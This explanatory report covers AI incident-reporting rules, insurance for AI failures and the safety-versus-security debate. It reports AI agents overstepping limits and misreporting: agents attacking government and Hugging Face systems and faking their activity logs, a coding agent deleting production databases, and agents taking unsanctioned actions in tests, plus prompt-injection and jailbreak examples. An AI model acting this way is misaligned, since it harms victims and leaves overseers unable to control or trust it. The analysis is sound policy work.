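Most of the reporting rules don't cover a chatbot that gives a bad answer. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, but none of the rules in the table would require a report, because the chatbot did not expose his data, injure him or damage any infrastructure. They also wouldn't require one for the slur from the retailer's chatbot or the court cases that ChatGPT invented for lawyers.

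A failure that involves personal data can fall under the GDPR even if there was no attack. If a shop's chatbot gives one customer another customer's address, that is an accidental disclosure. If a company's agent deletes a year of customers' emails by mistake, that is probably an accidental loss, although the company may not have to notify anyone if it can restore the emails from a backup within minutes.

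It is less clear whether false statements about people must be reported. If the recruitment tool invents a two-year gap in a nurse's career, she can have the error corrected under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. But a personal data breach requires a "breach of security", and an ordinary mistake in a summary is not obviously one. The case for reporting is stronger if the tool overwrites her original record, because that looks like an accidental alteration.

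An AI system's answer can be reportable under the AI Act if it causes severe harm. If the hospital's false summary omits a penicillin allergy and the patient dies, the death meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. But *Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, limits reports about medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting system. If the summary tool is a medical device, the manufacturer would therefore report the death under that law. For other high-risk systems, reports under Article 73 are unlikely before December 2027, when the first postponed duties start to apply.

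The Code of Practice covers serious harm to mental as well as physical health. If a general-purpose chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself and he was badly injured, the model's provider might have 15 days to report it, or 10 if he died. The provider would first have to learn of the injury and find a link to its model, which may be difficult if another company runs the chatbot.

These rules mostly don't require jailbreaks to be reported until someone is harmed. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological questions does not in itself cause any of the harms in the AI Act's definition. SB 53 would not cover it either unless the model had deceived its developer, and a user deceiving the model doesn't count.

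In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website, and used credentials they had found online to retrieve public Census Bureau data. OpenAI denied that any of this was a breach, and the agencies found no evidence of access to private information. A reporting rule based on data loss would therefore not cover these events, but the attempted hack might still meet the federal statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which doesn't require a loss.

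### How long disclosure takes

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI, keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that on 30 October 2026 the list had 59 incidents, which took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to the incident's disclosure was 70 days.

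Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. An outside engineer could seldom tell from them whether her own company's agent had the same problem.

Manifold has a commercial interest in making rogue agents look like a neglected problem, and it chose which incidents to include. The list also leaves out any incidents that companies are still hiding, so the true median delay could be much longer. The 59 incidents may include several that a single developer announced together, which would give that developer's delay a large weight.

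Manifold counts the 70 days from the agent's first action, while legal deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the figure doesn't measure lateness under any law. For part of that time, nobody may have noticed what the agent had done. The choice of starting point can also greatly change the length of the delay. OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face eight days after the last day the outside researchers examined, but about two months after its first irregular findings in May.

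Even so, 70 days is a long time for a victim whose stolen credentials still work. One security executive quoted by IT Brew thinks it "might as well be two years", though he accepts that companies need time to close the weaknesses first. Deadlines can also be too short for a thorough analysis, according to the NIST workshop slides. An early warning followed by a fuller report can address both concerns. NIS2 takes this approach, with a notice within 24 hours and a report a month later. For AI incidents, Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a simple notice if a full report would interfere with the response, with the details to follow once the incident is over.

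## Insurance for hallucinations, harmful outputs and model errors

A business that has an AI incident may have to pay legal fees and compensate the people it harmed, and it may lose sales. It can insure against some of these costs, but usually needs several policies, each for a different kind of loss. Insurers wrote much of the standard wording before companies had chatbots that could give customers a false refund policy. If a failure doesn't match the definitions in any of its policies, the business bears the cost itself.

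### What triggers a cyber policy

A cyber policy pays only after a trigger, which is an event that the policy defines. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists "security failure", "privacy event" and "network interruption" among the usual terms and warns that their definitions vary between policies.

The town council of Barton-upon-Humber, in England, has published the policy it bought for the year from June 2025. The seller was Coalition (2026), a cyber insurance company that should not be confused with the Coalition for Secure AI. The council paid £198.24, including tax, for up to £250,000 of cover. Three of the policy's triggers matter most here:

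- A security failure occurs when the security of the council's computer systems fails and this leads to unauthorised use, damaged data, malicious code sent to others or a denial-of-service attack.
- A data breach occurs when somebody obtains or discloses protected information in a way the council did not authorise.
- A systems failure is an unplanned disruption, damage or failure of the computer systems that has some other cause.

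The second and third triggers don't require an attacker. If the council's chatbot gave one resident another resident's address by mistake, that would probably be a data breach. Coverage therefore depends mainly on whether computer systems or data were harmed, and less on whether anybody attacked them.

A wrong answer from a working model usually harms neither computers nor data. Suppose the chatbot tells a resident that she has until Friday to apply for a grant, when the deadline is Monday. The computers are running normally and no data has leaked, so none of the three triggers applies. The council could argue that the software failed, but the definition of a systems failure excludes design failures in third-party software, and a small council would almost certainly be using another company's model.

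Coverage is less clear when an agent destroys data. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) argues that a cyber policy might not pay, because such policies are written with an intruder in mind and this agent had valid credentials. Under the council's policy, the deletion could still count as a systems failure, in which case the insurer would pay to restore the data. But the insurer might argue that the agent's behaviour was a design failure in third-party software.

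Coverage can also depend more on the type of harm than on what triggered it. If a stranger's hidden instruction makes a hospital's AI summary omit a patient's penicillin allergy, the hospital has probably suffered a security failure. The council's policy would pay an expert to investigate that failure, but it excludes claims for physical injury, so it would not compensate the patient.

### Liability policies and silent cover

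Professional liability insurance, or errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers claims that a mistake in professional work harmed a client. A lawyer who cited an invented court case would claim under this policy, and technology companies buy a version for faulty software and services. General liability insurance covers more ordinary claims by outsiders, including claims for bodily injury, property damage, defamation and some privacy violations. Product liability insurance covers harm from goods a business has sold, such as a talking doll that tells a child to drink bleach.

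Many of these policies don't mention AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent AI" for losses that involve AI and fall under a policy whose wording did not clearly address AI. The lawyer's policy might cover the invented case because it covers careless research, whatever tool the lawyer used. Neither the lawyer nor the insurer can be sure until somebody makes a claim.

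The term comes from "silent cyber". After the destructive NotPetya malware spread in 2017, insurers faced cyber losses under policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers operate, then told those insurers to explicitly include or exclude such losses. According to Leung and colleagues, insurers are now making the same choice about AI.

### Exclusions for AI

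The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. With the broadest, CG 40 47, a general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 is for product liability cover.

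The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", as quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition does not distinguish between a model that was attacked and one that made a mistake. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's alert, adds that the exclusion may apply even if AI was only one of several causes. For example, if a builder used a chatbot's wrong figure for a beam's strength and also skipped an inspection, the insurer could refuse the whole claim because the chatbot contributed to the accident.

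W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has a wider exclusion for other policies, namely E&O, fiduciary liability, and directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers. The exclusion bars claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. According to Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who act for policyholders, it also applies to statements about AI, breaches of AI laws and regulators' demands to investigate AI risks.

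Small differences in an exclusion's wording can change whether a claim is covered. An absolute exclusion in DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), slides for insurers at Lloyd's, applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". An accountant whose policy has this exclusion might lose cover because a client prepared receipts with a chatbot. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another version that applies only if the insured business itself used generative AI, but excludes any claim "in any way involving" that use.

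It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. However, insurers may not use the exclusions they file. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its filed exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

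### Cover written for AI

Some insurers instead name AI as something they cover. Coalition (2024) introduced an endorsement, or amendment to a policy, that counts an "AI security event" as a security failure. Such an event is a failure of the security of computer systems "caused by any artificial intelligence technology", and the definition gives prompt injection as an example. The town council's policy has a version of the endorsement.

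After a prompt injection, an insurer could deny that there was any unauthorised access, because the model that obeyed the hidden instruction may already have had permission to read the stolen files. Leung and colleagues use this question to illustrate silent cover, and the endorsement settles it. But an AI security event still requires a failure of security, so the endorsement does not cover a chatbot simply getting a deadline wrong.

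Coalition's marketing goes further than the council's endorsement. Its post *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) mentions the "gray area of model hallucinations" and claims that customers no longer have to argue that a language model's failure was a wrongful act. The post describes a newer policy, whose wording may differ, and carries a disclaimer. Leung and colleagues warn that marketing and contract wording can differ. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, largely from public materials, and treat their count of threats insurers expressly cover as an upper limit.

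Other products insure the model's performance. Armilla, a Canadian company that sells insurance on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, launched a policy in 2025 with the insurer Chaucer. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the policy covers third-party claims over hallucinations, declining performance and other deviations from expected behaviour, and the cost of defending against those claims.

A single hallucination is not enough to trigger a payout under the policy described in *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a press article that Armilla reposted. The insurer must judge that the model has performed below initial expectations. The policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but a chatbot that had been 85% accurate from the start might never qualify, even though it would make errors just as often.

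Proving what caused a particular claim could also be difficult. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, it would give 1,500 wrong answers in every 10,000 instead of 500. A customer who received one of the 1,500 could rarely show that the chatbot would have answered her correctly before the fall. Armilla's launch announcement describes the trigger more broadly, as AI that fails to perform as intended or makes errors that lead to damages, so the outcome of a claim would depend on the contract.

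Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold similar cover, called aiSure, since 2018. Leung and colleagues describe it as a performance guarantee mainly against model drift. A model drifts when it becomes less accurate because the world no longer resembles its training data, so hallucination at a steady rate does not count as drift.

Chaucer and Armilla also offer a combined product, with separate cyber and AI policies and fixed rules for dividing a loss between them. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* reports that Chaucer's policy covers breaches, outages and faulty technology services, while Armilla's covers liability for the AI's behaviour. The fixed rules should keep the insurers from sending the customer back and forth. But someone still has to find out whether a false answer came from a hidden instruction or from the model alone.

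### Four losses under the wordings

**Stolen data after prompt injection.** An attacker hides an instruction in an email, and a company's AI assistant sends him customer records. Coalition's endorsement names this method, and its web page of examples, *AI Coverage*, says the cover for breach response costs would apply. A cyber policy that doesn't mention AI might well pay too, but the insurer could dispute whether the access was unauthorised.

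**A hallucinated promise.** An airline's chatbot invents a discount, and a tribunal makes the airline honour it, much as in Moffatt v. Air Canada. Coalition's policy covers technology errors only in services or products that the business provides to others for a fee under a written contract. An airline's own help page doesn't qualify, and the town council didn't buy this part of the cover. The policy's definition of damages also excludes returned fees and discounts the business offered. Moffatt's award was also less than the first £1,000 of each claim, which the council must pay itself.

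General liability insurance would probably not help, because the passenger lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Professional liability insurance is more likely to help if the false promise was part of a paid professional service, such as pension advice from a financial adviser.

**Defamatory output.** Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results contained the false statement that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to the complaint, the error cost Wolf River $25 million in sales in 2024. A smaller business facing such a claim could turn to Coalition's cover for media content, which includes defamation and applies to content "in any form". The business's general liability policy might also pay, unless it contained exclusion CG 40 47 or CG 40 48.

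The same media cover includes the infliction of emotional distress, so it might pay a customer if a retailer's chatbot insulted them with a slur. But the policy excludes "any discrimination of any kind", which an insurer could cite if the slur was racist.

If an agent damages somebody else's systems and no attacker is involved, the operator would have to show that its own security had failed. That argument is plausible if the agent broke out of a closed test environment and sent malicious code to another company, because the endorsement covers security failures caused by AI itself. It is much less plausible if a business partner gave the agent access to its records and the agent deleted them, since the operator's security may have worked perfectly.

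The table's answers for general and professional liability apply only to policies without an AI exclusion. Adding CG 40 47 would change every answer in the general liability column to "no", and adding Berkley's exclusion would do the same in the professional liability column. "Unsettled" marks answers that depend on disputed or untested wording.

| Loss | Coalition's cyber wording | General liability | Professional liability | Armilla's AI cover |
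|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stolen by prompt injection | Yes | Unsettled, for some privacy claims | Unsettled, if the data belonged to a client | Probably no, a matter for cyber cover |
| Hallucinated promise | Probably no | Probably no | Unsettled, if part of a professional service | Unsettled, but not for one mistake |
| Defamatory output | Probably yes, with media cover | Probably yes | Unsettled, if part of a professional service | Unsettled, but not for one mistake |
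| Agent damages another company's systems | Unsettled, depends on the operator's security | Probably no, deleted data is not physical damage | Unsettled, depends on the operator's own fault | Unsettled |

Infosecurity Magazine warns that even a policy that covers AI claims may set a lower limit for them, such as $500,000 in a policy with an overall limit of $5 million.

### Insurers and the agent incidents of 2026

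The agent intrusions of 2026 prompted insurers to review their cyber policies. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among them. They are considering whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does. Armilla's chief executive told Reuters that cyber policies will cover some losses from agents, but that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. He sells insurance for such cases, but the policy wordings support his claim.

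The victim of an attack by an AI agent usually has the easier claim. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, discusses the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, so a victim's policy may pay for the investigation, data recovery and lost business. Stewarts adds that exclusions that would block such claims are not yet common, and that brokers and customers would resist them because a cyber policy without this cover might be worth little.

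The company behind the agent is less likely to be covered. Its cyber policy may not cover attacks on others unless the event meets the policy's definition of a system failure, which is hard to show if the agent was acting outside the company's systems. Its errors and omissions (E&O) policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company, so a claimant would have to identify something the company's staff did or failed to do, such as leaving an internet connection open.

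Neither Stewarts nor Reuters reports a court ruling or a paid insurance claim for such a loss. This may be partly because, as Reuters notes, the incidents had caused no reported damage. Meanwhile, Morgan Lewis advises businesses to check whether their cover depends on an outside attacker, malicious intent or unauthorised credentials. It also recommends keeping each agent's logs, because insurance claims and reports to authorities may depend on them.

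### The insurers' reasons and the policyholders' reply

Insurers worry most about many customers having the same loss at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a £50,000 claim. It can expect to pay £5 million a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is £50,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about £500,000, so the total will be between £4 million and £6 million in about 19 years out of 20. Now suppose that all the shops use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that causes a £50,000 claim from every shop. The average is still £5 million a year,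 but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £500 million in one year out of 100. That payout could bankrupt the insurer even if its premiums would comfortably cover independent claims.

Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate that 1%. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* says insurers need to see claims over time before they decide what a policy should include. Past claims for human error are an imperfect guide, because an employee's bad email reaches one customer while a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to thousands, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out.

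Policyholders reply that the exclusions remove far more than the risks insurers fear. Harrington, an insurance writer, argues that replacing "artificial intelligence" with "computers" in Berkley's exclusion would make the policy useless, because businesses use computers for nearly everything. Coalition objects that a blanket exclusion lets an insurer reject a claim because an AI tool was present, even if human oversight was the main cause. Coalition competes with the insurers it criticises, and many of the lawyers who publish warnings about exclusions represent policyholders.

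The policyholders have a strong argument against absolute exclusions. An airline's mistake about its own fares doesn't make the same mistake more likely at every other airline, so the risk of correlated losses doesn't justify excluding it. An insurer could exclude only failures that affect many customers at once, as some already do, or limit its total payments for them. The lack of claims history is a better reason for caution about individual errors, but it justifies higher prices and lower limits at least as well as it justifies a complete exclusion.

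Businesses can buy separate AI cover to replace what an exclusion removes, but few seem to have done so. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risk to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have no AI-specific policy and that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Insurers that exclude AI will pay no AI claims, so they will be slow to build the claims history they lack.

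## Whether safety and security should be one discipline

Insurers, lawmakers and bounty programmes separate safety from security for particular purposes. Researchers also disagree more generally about whether the two should be one discipline, with shared methods, staff and institutions. Some want everyone who manages AI risk to consider both, some want a sharper distinction, and some want to use security methods for safety goals. Their positions are closer than they sound, because none of these researchers wants to abolish either field.

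### The case for considering both together

Qi and colleagues argue that specialists in each field miss things that specialists in the other would notice. The US Food and Drug Administration already had rules on managing safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that medical device manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. Language model developers have shown a similar gap. A 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues contains the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security.

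Security specialists have the opposite weakness, since they tend to dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it. In tests on image classifiers, a defence that attackers had beaten could still make a model much more robust to common distortions. Similarly, training a model to refuse harmful requests may not stop a skilled jailbreaker, but it can still spare ordinary users a lot of harmful output.

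Jailbreaks also show what a safety specialist might overlook. Qi and colleagues argue that a safeguard is itself a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the answer is useless. They are responding to critics who think jailbreaks hardly matter because the bomb-making advice people get from current models is too naive to be dangerous. Researchers who learn to protect safeguards now will be better prepared when models can give more dangerous answers. This is a good reason to study jailbreaks, though minor failures such as rude replies don't all need an urgent response.

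Qi and colleagues' framework compares the two fields by what they protect, what they guard against, how they estimate risk, and how governments and courts treat them. Safety mainly protects the outside world from accidents, and security mainly protects the system from adversaries. The researchers use "incorporating both" to mean that risk managers should state both sets of aims and which threats they considered. For example, a red team should say whether it is imitating ordinary users or determined attackers. None of this requires merging the two fields into a single department or profession.

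Stating both aims also matters in diplomacy, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and a negotiator who uses it has to explain which is meant. When the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear technology, it was often more willing to share safety techniques than security techniques, because the latter could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. An agreement on "AI safety" could run into the same difficulty if one government thought the term included security and the other did not.

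### The case for a clear distinction

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They explain the difference using the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob.

Noise on the line may corrupt the message by accident. Alice can guard against this by sending a checksum with the message, a short number she calculates from it by a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something has changed.

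The checksum doesn't stop Eve, who intercepts the message and rewrites it. She knows the public rule too, so she calculates a new checksum for her version, and Bob's check succeeds. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a key that only she and Bob know. Eve can still change the message, but she can't produce the matching code without the key.

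The analogy strongly supports keeping the fields apart, because a method that works well against accidents can be useless against an adversary. Lin and colleagues expect a clear distinction to help researchers choose methods, funders divide their money and lawmakers write suitable rules. They accept that "AI safety" can be a broad term in public debate. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses it that way and includes malicious use. But Lin and colleagues think a maturing field needs more precise terms, especially when some writers treat security as part of safety and others do the reverse.

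They divide misuse by the same test. A patient's reliance on wrong medical advice is misuse in the safety sense, while an attacker who gets past a model's filters commits misuse in the security sense. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a fake bank email and gets one is harder to classify. He intends harm, which suggests security, but he hasn't attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. The harm might count as unintended if the developer's intentions are what matter, but the definition doesn't specify whose.

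Misaligned agents raise a deeper problem for the analogy. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, and the analogy compares safety tools to checksums. But OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face intrusion. A checksum would not reveal the change if the agent could recalculate the checksum, but a code based on a key the agent doesn't have would. The choice of tool therefore depends on whether the source of the error can adapt to the check, which an agent can do even if no human has bad intentions.

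Like Qi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues recommend one framework for managing AI risk, with tests for both safety and security failures, a joint incident response and teams from several professions. The main difference is that Lin and colleagues want everyone to use the two terms in the same way, while Qi and colleagues want people to cover both aims whatever terms they use.

### Security methods for safety goals

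In the opinion article *Security methods, safety goals*, Leal (2025), a practitioner who tests AI systems, proposes a different division of labour, in which adversarial testing is a security method that should serve safety outcomes. Testers decide who might want to break the system, try known attacks at scale and pass the results to engineers, as they would for any software. But he argues that they should judge their success by how much harm they prevent, such as fraud or instructions for self-harm, not only by how many attacks they block.

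Suppose testers find 100 prompts that break a shop's chatbot. Ninety-nine make it rude, and one makes it send a refund to a stranger. A team that fixed only the 99 could report a 99% reduction in successful attacks while leaving the most expensive one unfixed.

Leal bases his view partly on a test of 24 models set up as company chatbots with identical safeguards. Attackers could exploit every one, with success rates from a few per cent to well over 60%. The article doesn't define a successful attack, so the figures are hard to interpret, but the range suggests that the same safeguards can work much better on one model than on another.

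He warns against treating the work as only one of the two. A company that calls it security may measure breaches but neglect bias, deception or misaligned agents, while one that calls it safety may produce impressive policy documents but a chatbot that fails the first time someone competent tries to jailbreak it.

His proposal is the most useful of the three for a company that already has a security team, because it changes what the team measures without requiring a new one. But it covers less than it seems to, because testing that starts with an attacker may never reveal how a chatbot treats a distressed customer. Microsoft's red team found it necessary to imitate such users as well as attackers.

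### Whether anyone can know the intent in time

A distinction based on intent is easier to apply before an incident than during one. Alice can decide to use an authentication code because she considers an attack possible, without knowing whether Eve is listening. Lin and colleagues mainly hope to help funders, researchers and designers, who can work with assumptions of this kind.

The clerk who discovered the 40 wrong refunds was in a different position, because somebody had to stop the payments before anyone knew whether an attacker was behind them. Intent can remain unclear even afterwards. Qi and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly, as an example of a system that people may provoke just for amusement. Intent is therefore useful for planning, but it is a poor way to decide who should respond first to an incident.

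### Average cases and worst cases

Safety engineers can often estimate how frequently a fault will occur, because accidents follow fairly stable patterns. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods, so past frequencies are little help in predicting what they will do next. Qi and colleagues describe the difference as two mathematical problems. If L(m, x) is the harm that model m does when it receives input x, a safety engineer looks for the model with the lowest average L over likely inputs, while a security engineer looks for the model with the lowest maximum L over the inputs an attacker could choose.

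Suppose a rare combination of words makes a hospital's model omit an allergy in one summary out of a million. At 10,000 summaries a day, this would happen by accident about once every 100 days. An attacker who knew the words and could insert them into a patient's letter could make it happen every time.

Worst-case reasoning can also make a system less safe. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them, but this can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. If it raised the share of wrong summaries at the hospital from 1% to 1.5%, there would be 50 more every day. The training would be worthwhile only if the hospital expected many attacks or very harmful ones.

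A worst-case test is nearly useless for measuring ordinary hallucination, because almost any language model will make something up in response to some question. Two models could both fail the test even if one was wrong ten times as often as the other. Most users care about how often a model is wrong and how serious its errors are.

Worst-case reasoning suits some failures without an adversary much better than others. When a single failure could be catastrophic, a low average failure rate offers little reassurance, and Qi and colleagues recommend security strong enough to limit the damage even in the worst case. A capable agent may also search for any route to its goal and find the same weak point an attacker would, so its operator should plan for the weakest barrier rather than the average one.

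This is also a difficulty for Leal's measure. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its size, but an attacker can change the probability by choosing a different method. A security team can still rank attacks by the damage they would do, though it should be more cautious about combining them into a single figure.

### Shared controls and different remedies

Supporters of treating safety and security as one discipline can point to controls that serve both, such as limits on an agent's permissions. An off switch also serves both if an intruder cannot disable it. Lin and colleagues compare this to a building's sprinklers, which prevent accidental harm but need protection from tampering. Cisco's combined taxonomy relies on such overlaps, whereas the Coalition for Secure AI's charter leaves content safety to others.

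A control used for both safety and security may work for one and fail for the other. For example, developers can put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the text their models write. The watermark helps identify AI-generated text if nobody has tried to remove it, but a determined person can remove it by rewording the text without changing its meaning. Qi and colleagues warn that lawmakers may require watermarks for good safety reasons and then expect them to solve the security problem too.

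Some controls improve either safety or security at the expense of the other. If a developer explains in detail how a model reaches its answers, engineers can find faults and signs of manipulation more easily, but attackers may learn where the model is weak.

Safety and security differ more in their remedies after a failure than in their controls. Engineers might respond to an attack by closing a route into the system, and to a biased model by changing its training data. The legal consequences may differ too. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law a company that built no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model caused. If the company had followed best practice and a user bypassed its safeguards, a court might decide that the company did not cause the harm.

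The shared controls justify common planning and a common first response, but not a common test of success. A company that buys one watermarking tool should still check separately how much unaltered text it identifies and how easily somebody can defeat it.

### The renaming of the UK institute

The strongest worry about combining the fields is that security would crowd out attention to bias and other social harms. Two governments have renamed their AI safety institutes since 2025, which is some evidence on this point.

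The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Michelle Donelan, the minister at the time, called it the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety "for the public interest", according to SC Magazine UK. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, her successor, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the same day, says the institute's name reflects a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. The press release also says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) gave similar reasons for the name in a letter to the chair of the Commons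 science committee.

Kyle also claimed in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the government gave up little work on bias, but it ruled out such work for the future. Assured (2025) reports that the remit no longer covers misinformation either, and that the change worried experts. The press release mentions only bias and freedom of speech and doesn't name another body to take on either.

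AI Now, which researches the social effects of AI, also criticised the change, but on security grounds. It objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. It argued that these uses themselves threaten national security because the most advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities.

The word "security" in the new name means something close to national security and serious crime, not only the protection of computer systems. Qi and colleagues' framework would count preventing fraud and chemical weapons as safety, because both harm the outside world. The AI Security Institute's remit also still included agents that misbehave without an attacker. Kyle raised agents that act without human direction in his Munich speech, and in 2026 the institute discovered that agents in its own tests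 had taken unsanctioned actions. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would be broad enough to include bias if a minister wanted to restore it.

### The two renamings of the US institute

People argued about the scope of the US AI Safety Institute before the government renamed it. At a panel that Qi and colleagues describe, some speakers worried that the definition of AI safety was growing too broad, and others replied that the institute could not meet its aims without a broader definition.

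In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he also wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

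Security remained part of the centre's work, although its new name contained neither "safety" nor "security". The centre stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025), and its tasks included developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems (SSTI). Lutnick's list of risks was open-ended, so it did not formally exclude bias, but it left little room for problems such as a recruitment tool that discriminates or a chatbot that invents a refund policy.

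Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the change shifted priorities from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, defended the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He thought the core mission remained the same under a new name, and took its survival as a sign of bipartisan support.

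About a year later, NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities that advised the institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of the consortium's six new task groups covers bias and the limitations of generative AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, this group also studies misinformation and flawed reasoning, and NIST intends the work to support intelligence analysts who use language models. The consortium therefore still covers bias, but for a narrower purpose, and its work may do little for people such as rejected job applicants.

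The second renaming followed President Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence". TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that the order justified the term by the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST was using the new name by November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still gives its purpose as "harnessing and securing" the potential of commercial systems, now called "SI systems".

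By then, critics were more worried about the centre's independence than its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect closer contact with the president to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

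The centre had stopped publishing its assessments of models in June, before the second renaming, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its budget is $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the UK institute's according to ABC News and a little over a sixth according to Transformer. Transformer also notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. Money, staff and permission to publish probably explain more of that difference than the two bodies' names do.

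### Whether a merger would crowd out social harm

Neither government merged two disciplines, so the renamings are only indirect evidence about what a merger would do. The UK case shows that an institution that defines itself by security can drop bias, even if it keeps other problems that involve no attacker. Bias rarely causes a sudden catastrophe and involves no criminal for a misuse team to pursue, so a team that had to rank it against help with biological weapons would usually put bias second.

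Narrowing the remit can still be reasonable. An institute with a limited number of scientists may achieve more by focusing on a few severe risks than by trying to address every complaint about AI. This holds only if somebody else has the staff and authority to deal with problems such as a recruitment tool that treats women unfairly.

Keeping the disciplines separate would not guarantee work on bias either. A government could fund a security institute well and close the safety one, and having separate names would make that cut easier. Work on bias is better protected under either arrangement if the institution's written remit includes it and the budget pays for staff to do it. For a company, that could mean requiring the team that tests its recruitment tool for hidden instructions to also compare how the tool ranks equally qualified men and women, and to report both results before launch.
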